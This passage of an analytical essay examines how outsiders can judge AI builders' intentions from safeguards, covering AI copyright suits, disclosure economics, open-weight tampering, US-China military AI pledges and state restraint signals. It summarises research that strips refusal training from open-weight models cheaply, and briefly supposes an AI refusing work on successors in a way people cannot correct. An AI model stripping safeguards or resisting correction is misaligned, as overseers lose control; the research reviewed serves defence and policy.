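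This is a fair inference about knowledge, but it isn't evidence of a bad purpose, just as installing a fire extinguisher shows only that a shop owner knows fires happen. If courts punished builders for such knowledge, cautious lawyers might advise them to leave safeguards out, and a missing safeguard would then be weaker evidence of bad intent. Cox has reduced this danger in copyright cases because knowledge alone is no longer enough for liability. AI Musicpreneur reports that the publishers have since dropped their claims that Anthropic was responsible for users' infringement.

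Hollywood studios have made the opposite argument against Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator. In their June 2025 complaint, Disney and Universal (2025) objected that Midjourney had not adopted technical measures that other AI services use to prevent infringement. Warner Bros. later made a similar allegation. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked the court in July 2026 to rule for it on the claims about users' infringement, arguing that the studios had not alleged that it encouraged anyone to infringe. The studios replied in August that Cox still permits claims of intentional promotion.

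The comparison with competitors helps the studios rebut any claim that filters are impractical. After Cox, though, they will probably also need evidence of promotion. They had such evidence in a separate case against MiniMax, a Chinese company whose video generator they accuse of copying their characters. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), MiniMax had used the characters in its advertisements, and the judge found this enough for the inducement claim to proceed.

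Each of these legal tests has a different weakness that a dishonest builder could exploit:

| Test | Main evidence of purpose | How a dishonest builder might pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The provider's documents and sales materials | Describe a harmless purpose consistently |
| FDA regulation | Claims, design and circumstances of sale | Avoid medical claims and let users discover the medical use |
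| US export rules | Technical properties and development records | Develop a civilian version alongside the military one and keep the papers |
| US copyright law | Encouragement, or the lack of any substantial lawful use | Include a real lawful use and never promote the unlawful one |

### When does silence look bad?

As the earlier arithmetic showed, when nearly every honest builder includes a safeguard, its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. Safeguards are not yet that common among honest builders of general-purpose agents. Absence is also more informative when the safeguard is cheap, works well and would not interfere with honest use. Turning down a free safeguard is more incriminating than merely lacking one, and so is removing one to avoid learning about misuse. American patent law treats this kind of "willful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge.

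Economists have a more general explanation for why withholding evidence can look bad. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that sellers may reveal everything about their products even if no law requires it.

Suppose five security firms can each prove what share of its agents' jobs the network owners ordered. The shares are 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Customers know these five figures but not which firm has which, and they trust each firm according to their best estimate of its share.

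1. If nobody discloses, customers assume the average, 60%. The firms at 100% and 80% can do better by proving their figures.
2. The average among the remaining three is now 40%, so the firm at 60% discloses too.
3. The average among the last two is 30%, so the firm at 40% discloses.
4. Only the firm at 20% is left, and customers can work out its figure from its silence.

Economists call this unravelling. It would be very useful for judging AI builders, because an outsider would not need to force anyone to open their records. But it relies on several assumptions:

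- Every firm has the evidence, and customers know that it does.
- Disclosing the evidence costs little.
- Customers can check the evidence, so a firm can stay silent but cannot lie.
- Every firm wants customers to think its share is as high as possible.
- Customers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

A laboratory experiment casts doubt on the last assumption. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders could reveal or withhold a number. Receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld it, so those with unfavorable numbers could profit by withholding them.

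Cost is the main problem for small firms. Suppose that paying to prove its figure hurts a firm as much as losing 25 percentage points of trust. The firms at 100% and 80% still disclose, but the average among the other three is 40%, so the firm at 60% would gain only 20 points by disclosing and stays silent, as do the two worse firms. An audit often has a large fixed cost. A €50,000 audit would take a quarter of the revenue of a company that earns €200,000 a year, but only 0.025% of the revenue of one that earns €200 million. A regulator who treated silence as a sign of guilt would therefore tend to suspect companies because of their small size.

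Open-source developers may have no evidence to disclose. They can show what their code does, but once people download it, they usually can't see who runs it or against whom. The developers of CyberStrikeAI, for example, could not have proved that its users were all authorised testers. If half the firms of each of the five kinds in the example had no records, customers would trust a silent firm at about 51%. The firms at 40% and 20% that did have records could then stay silent and be mistaken for firms that had none.

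A missing filter is also weaker evidence against an open-source project than against a company that runs a model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the code can delete a filter, so an honest developer might reasonably spend little time on one. That reasoning would not excuse a developer who advertised the lack of a filter to people planning break-ins.

Nearly all the assumptions fail for secret defence work. A contractor may have excellent evidence of what its system is for but face prison for disclosing it. Outsiders couldn't check a partial disclosure against what remained classified, and the army that ordered the system might want neighbouring countries to fear the worst. A contractor would refuse to comment whether its system was for missile defence or for planning a surprise attack, so outsiders couldn't infer the intended use from its silence.

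## Will a safeguard that is honest today still hold later?

Even a contractor that opened all its records could show only what its system was for on the day of the inspection. The security firm's agent could pass a March inspection in which nobody lied and still be breaking into strangers' networks by June.

### Updates, copies and new owners

Developers update AI products often, and an inspector's findings apply only to the version the inspector saw. Suppose the security firm updates its agent every week, and each update has a 2% chance of breaking the self-evaluation layer without anyone noticing. The chance that the layer still works is about 78% after 12 updates and about 35% after a year. Attestation would reveal that the software had changed, but not whether the change broke the layer or was an honest bug fix, because every update produces a new hash. The outsider would have to examine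 every update or persuade the firm to stop making them, which would soon make a security product useless.

Products also change owners, and copies of a product can outlast it. Anyone who holds an independent copy of the hacking tool CyberStrikeAI, for example, can remove its oversight features at any time.

Armed forces can change how they use a system even faster. Changing one setting may be enough to let a drone act without a person's approval, so neighbours would get no warning. A new government may also have different plans for the drones it inherits.

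### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Developers usually train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how a state could make believable promises about AI, notes that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo this training. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the training of the largest Llama 2 chat model to refuse such requests for less than $200.

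Researchers have been looking for safeguards that survive fine-tuning (further training on a relatively small set of examples). The results so far are mostly discouraging, as the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) indicates. It is also hard to tell which defences are best, because researchers have used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to provide a common standard by testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Until developers adopt something like it, "tamper-resistant" on a product page will have no agreed meaning.

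The most encouraging evidence comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without material related to biological threats withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They resisted better than the alternatives in all but one comparison, and ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge. But one class of attack did surprisingly well when the researchers used multiple-choice questions. The results also cover only the tampering the researchers tried, and a well-funded laboratory could try more.

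Refusal training leaves the ability in the model, and the owner can remove the training, just as it could remove the fins that mark a B-52. Filtering the training data is closer to building an aircraft without a bomb bay, because it aims to keep the model from gaining the ability at all. The security firm can't filter out its agent's most worrying ability, though, because its clients pay for that ability.

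Like CyberStrikeAI's oversight features, even a durable safeguard in a downloaded model says little about the people now running it.

### A state that expects to grow stronger

Patell and Guest study a much larger version of the same problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a "decisive strategic advantage" from powerful AI to threaten their existence. Such an advantage would let the United States get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it unclear whether this is possible. But if a government believed the United States would soon have such an advantage, and feared for its own country's survival, it might attack before the United States obtained it.

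Two problems make this harder than ordinary reassurance. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a promise has to hold in a future where the state that made it is far stronger and has far less to fear from breaking it. A fine that would hurt today might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a state's goals can change. Models of signalling usually assume that these goals stay fixed, but governments lose elections, and leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

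Invented numbers can illustrate their model. The rival doesn't know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. Without a convincing signal of restraint, the rival starts a preventive war that leaves each side 20 worse off. If the rival holds back, the United States gets its advantage. A restrained government gains nothing from using that advantage, while an aggressive one gains 100.

| American government | Result if the rival attacks first | Result if the rival holds back | Most it would pay to be trusted |
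| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrained | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Aggressive | −20 | 100 | 120 |

Sunk costs fail here because the aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted, so it would match any payment the restrained one was willing to make. Only the aggressive government would pay more than 20, so a payment that large should make the rival more suspicious. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since both governments owe them whether or not they attack later. Spence's productive applicants could separate themselves because education cost them less and the reward was the same for everyone, whereas here the costs are the same and the aggressive government gets the larger reward.

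A penalty that falls only on a government that attacks works better. If the penalty is at least 100, even the aggressive government has nothing to gain by attacking. Both kinds of government would then accept the penalty and keep their word. The rival still couldn't tell which kind it faced, but it would no longer need to know. I think this is the paper's most useful result for anyone judging safeguards, because it means an arrangement can reassure a rival without revealing anything about purpose.

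A penalty that large is hard to find. Tying hands usually relies on reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Foreign governments normally punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that had become dominant might not mind. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but they doubt it would be enough.

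A penalty could also expose an aggressive government, but in their model this happens only if that government would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use, perhaps because it expected the rival to catch up. With the numbers above, the penalty would have to be at least 120 and the fear of losing the lead would have to weigh at least 20. The aggressive government would then reveal itself by refusing to send the signal and accepting the war that the signal was meant to prevent.

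The type-shift problem sets a further limit. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if the United States dominated it. Waiting is worthwhile for the rival only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is at most 20/200, or 10%. A rival that considered several future American elections might easily put the chance higher. This assumes the new government would attack despite the penalty. If the penalty were big enough to deter any government likely to take office, a change of leaders would matter much less.

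### Deposits and weapons that cannot attack first

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, which a state incurs now and recovers by keeping its word. Their main example is escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it attacked. This gives even a dominant country a material reason to keep its promise, whether or not a betrayal would shock anyone.

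It is difficult to decide when to return the deposit. If the United States recovers it on a fixed date, it could wait for that date and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of them in another country and run them remotely for as long as it liked, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the deposit could stay in place until some years after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

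Another difficulty is that a deposit Congress would approve today might be worth little to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might also take the deposit back by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time.

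A more drastic approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, is to act now in a way that makes a later attack difficult or impossible. A state might build AI that lacked the abilities needed for such an attack, or that had them but refused to use them against other countries even when its operator asked. Hardware-enabled guarantees might eventually help enforce the first option. Reliable refusal is an unsolved technical problem, and rivals would also need to know that the state had no secret system without these limits. Even a harmless-looking system that was good at science might invent something its owner could turn into a weapon.

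AI already helps to develop its successors, so a restricted system might help to build an unrestricted one. A system could refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same restriction, but that could also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a rule they had chosen badly.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. These "active shields" would have to make up a large part of a country's forces, or it could attack with the rest. They would also have to be hard to fool, since their owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would have reason to negotiate for tests that it secretly knew how to cheat. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself on entering another country's airspace, would be easier to agree on,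 because detecting a missile's location is far easier than determining who started a war.

A third proposal would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if evidence showed that the United States had struck first. The closest precedent offered is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A powerful state would find it harder to avoid an automatic punishment by arguing its case, but a rival could trigger the punishment with forged evidence, and the larger the punishment, the more damage a mistake would do.

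None of this is close to current policy. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such measures today, and far from obvious that it should.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Their main reply to the pessimistic reading is that a real rival would be uncertain. It might doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States was on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. A restraint measure only has to lower the rival's overall fear below the level at which it would risk a war.

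In the example, that level was 10%. Suppose a rival puts each of the three probabilities at 50%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The overall chance of disaster is then 12.5%, so the rival attacks. If a package of modest measures lowers the last probability from 50% to 35%, the overall chance falls to 8.75% and the rival waits, even though no single measure has proved anything about American intentions. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs less assurance, because the promise has to hold only until then.

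By the same arithmetic, such measures can leave the sender worse off. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons programmes, or changes to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, might suggest that the United States had made a breakthrough. If the measures that lowered the last probability to 35% also raised the middle one from 50% to 75%, the overall chance would be about 13%, slightly worse than before.

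I find the argument for partial reassurance generally persuasive, but it depends on numbers that nobody can measure. One is how frightened a government would have to be before it started a war. Governments don't announce this and may not know it themselves.

### Good behaviour from a rising power

Cooperation is also less reassuring when it comes from a state whose power is growing. Yoder points out that a weak state has to get along with stronger ones whatever it wants, so its cooperation shows little about how it will behave once it is strong. A rising state with hostile aims has a particular reason to cooperate, since an early challenge could provoke opposition that would stop its rise.

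Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had shown few signs of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved much the same way to keep its economy growing. The United States couldn't tell whether China was hostile, so it hedged by competing with China but didn't start a preventive war.

Cooperation is still informative. In models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently go after the disputed prize at once because they want it so badly. A state that waits is therefore less likely to be one of the greediest, though it may still be ambitious. By contrast, a rising state's threat to fight becomes more believable as the state grows, because fighting will do it less harm later. On Yoder's account, then, a rising state can more easily convince others that it would fight than that it wouldn't.

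This is a problem for military AI because both the United States and China hope the technology will make them stronger, so each has reason to discount the other's present safeguards. The safeguards may also lapse without any hostile plan. Suppose an army requires human approval before its drones attack, mainly because their software mistakes tractors for tanks. The army is being honest, and the rule protects its own troops as well as farmers. But as the software improves, approval prevents fewer mistakes while still slowing every attack, and eventually the army's own officers will ask why they need it.

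### What governments have promised about military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It calls on states to build in safeguards against failure, including the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China and Russia had not.

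The declaration isn't legally binding and sets up no inspections, so a state risks little by endorsing it or by later changing its mind. Its provision on deactivation covers only behaviour that the state did not intend, so it would give an army no reason to switch off drones that attacked a neighbour as planned.

Depending on how a ban defines autonomous weapons, an off switch could exempt a weapon without changing how it chooses its targets. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and "cannot be terminated". Under that definition, China can support a ban that leaves out nearly every autonomous system an army would want.

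At a meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House statement, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The promise was narrow and nobody could check it, but both governments put it in writing.

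Two years later the subject was broader and the two countries' accounts matched less well. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first would cover every shot a drone fired, while the second would allow a general to approve an offensive in the morning and leave the drones to choose targets for the rest of the day.

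Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of weapons or military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

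The agreement has some value because both governments have now publicly favoured human control in some form, and an official who abandons it will face questions. But a later American or Chinese government could choose the narrower of Bessent's two versions. Precise agreed wording would at least settle whether the promise covers every shot or only the start of a war, though it would not make either army easier to inspect.

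In September the two countries had agreed on some smaller, more concrete steps. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These steps don't show what either side's systems are for, but Patell and Guest argue that regular diplomacy helps with the type-shift problem, because each meeting gives a government fresh evidence about the people currently in charge. The incident channel could also help if a drone does something its owner didn't intend and the other side has to decide whether to believe it was unintended.

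### What would make a safeguard last longer?

A weapon could accept new software only if both the army and a neutral body had signed it, so the army couldn't remove the human approval step by itself. An honest army would worry about being unable to fix a fault during a war. The designers could let the army override the neutral body in an emergency, as long as doing so broke a seal or sent a message that the army couldn't suppress. A rival would then have no guarantee that the approval step was still in place, but it would be warned if the army had used the override.

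A warning is useful only if it arrives early enough. If a rival needs three weeks to move its forces out of danger, 30 days' notice of a change gives it real protection, while a week's notice gives it very little. A promise of notice also needs a way to enforce it when the change takes only a minute, which is why the second key matters. For AI models that governments use, Patell and Guest suggest a public process for changing a model's written rules, audits whenever somebody removes a restriction, and strict limits on who can use the unrestricted version. These measures would at least make it harder to change a model secretly and increase the number of people who would know about it.

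Inspectors also have to return repeatedly, preferably at unpredictable times. If they visit every 90 days, a cheat can remove a safeguard the day after a visit and use the system freely for almost three months. If they instead have a 1 in 90 chance of arriving on any given day, they make about the same number of visits, but a cheat who needs 30 days without the safeguard has roughly a 28% chance of being inspected during that time. Whether that chance is enough to deter cheating depends on the penalty.

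A fixed penalty becomes a weaker deterrent as the gain from breaking a promise grows. Suppose a builder or a government puts down a deposit of 50, which it is certain to lose if it breaks its promise, and it could gain 10 by breaking it this year. If AI doubles the possible gain every year, the gain will be 20 next year and 40 the year after, still less than the deposit. A year later it will be 80, more than the deposit, and the promise will no longer be worth keeping. A deposit that doubled along with the gain would keep working, provided that whoever held it was still strong enough to refuse to give it back.
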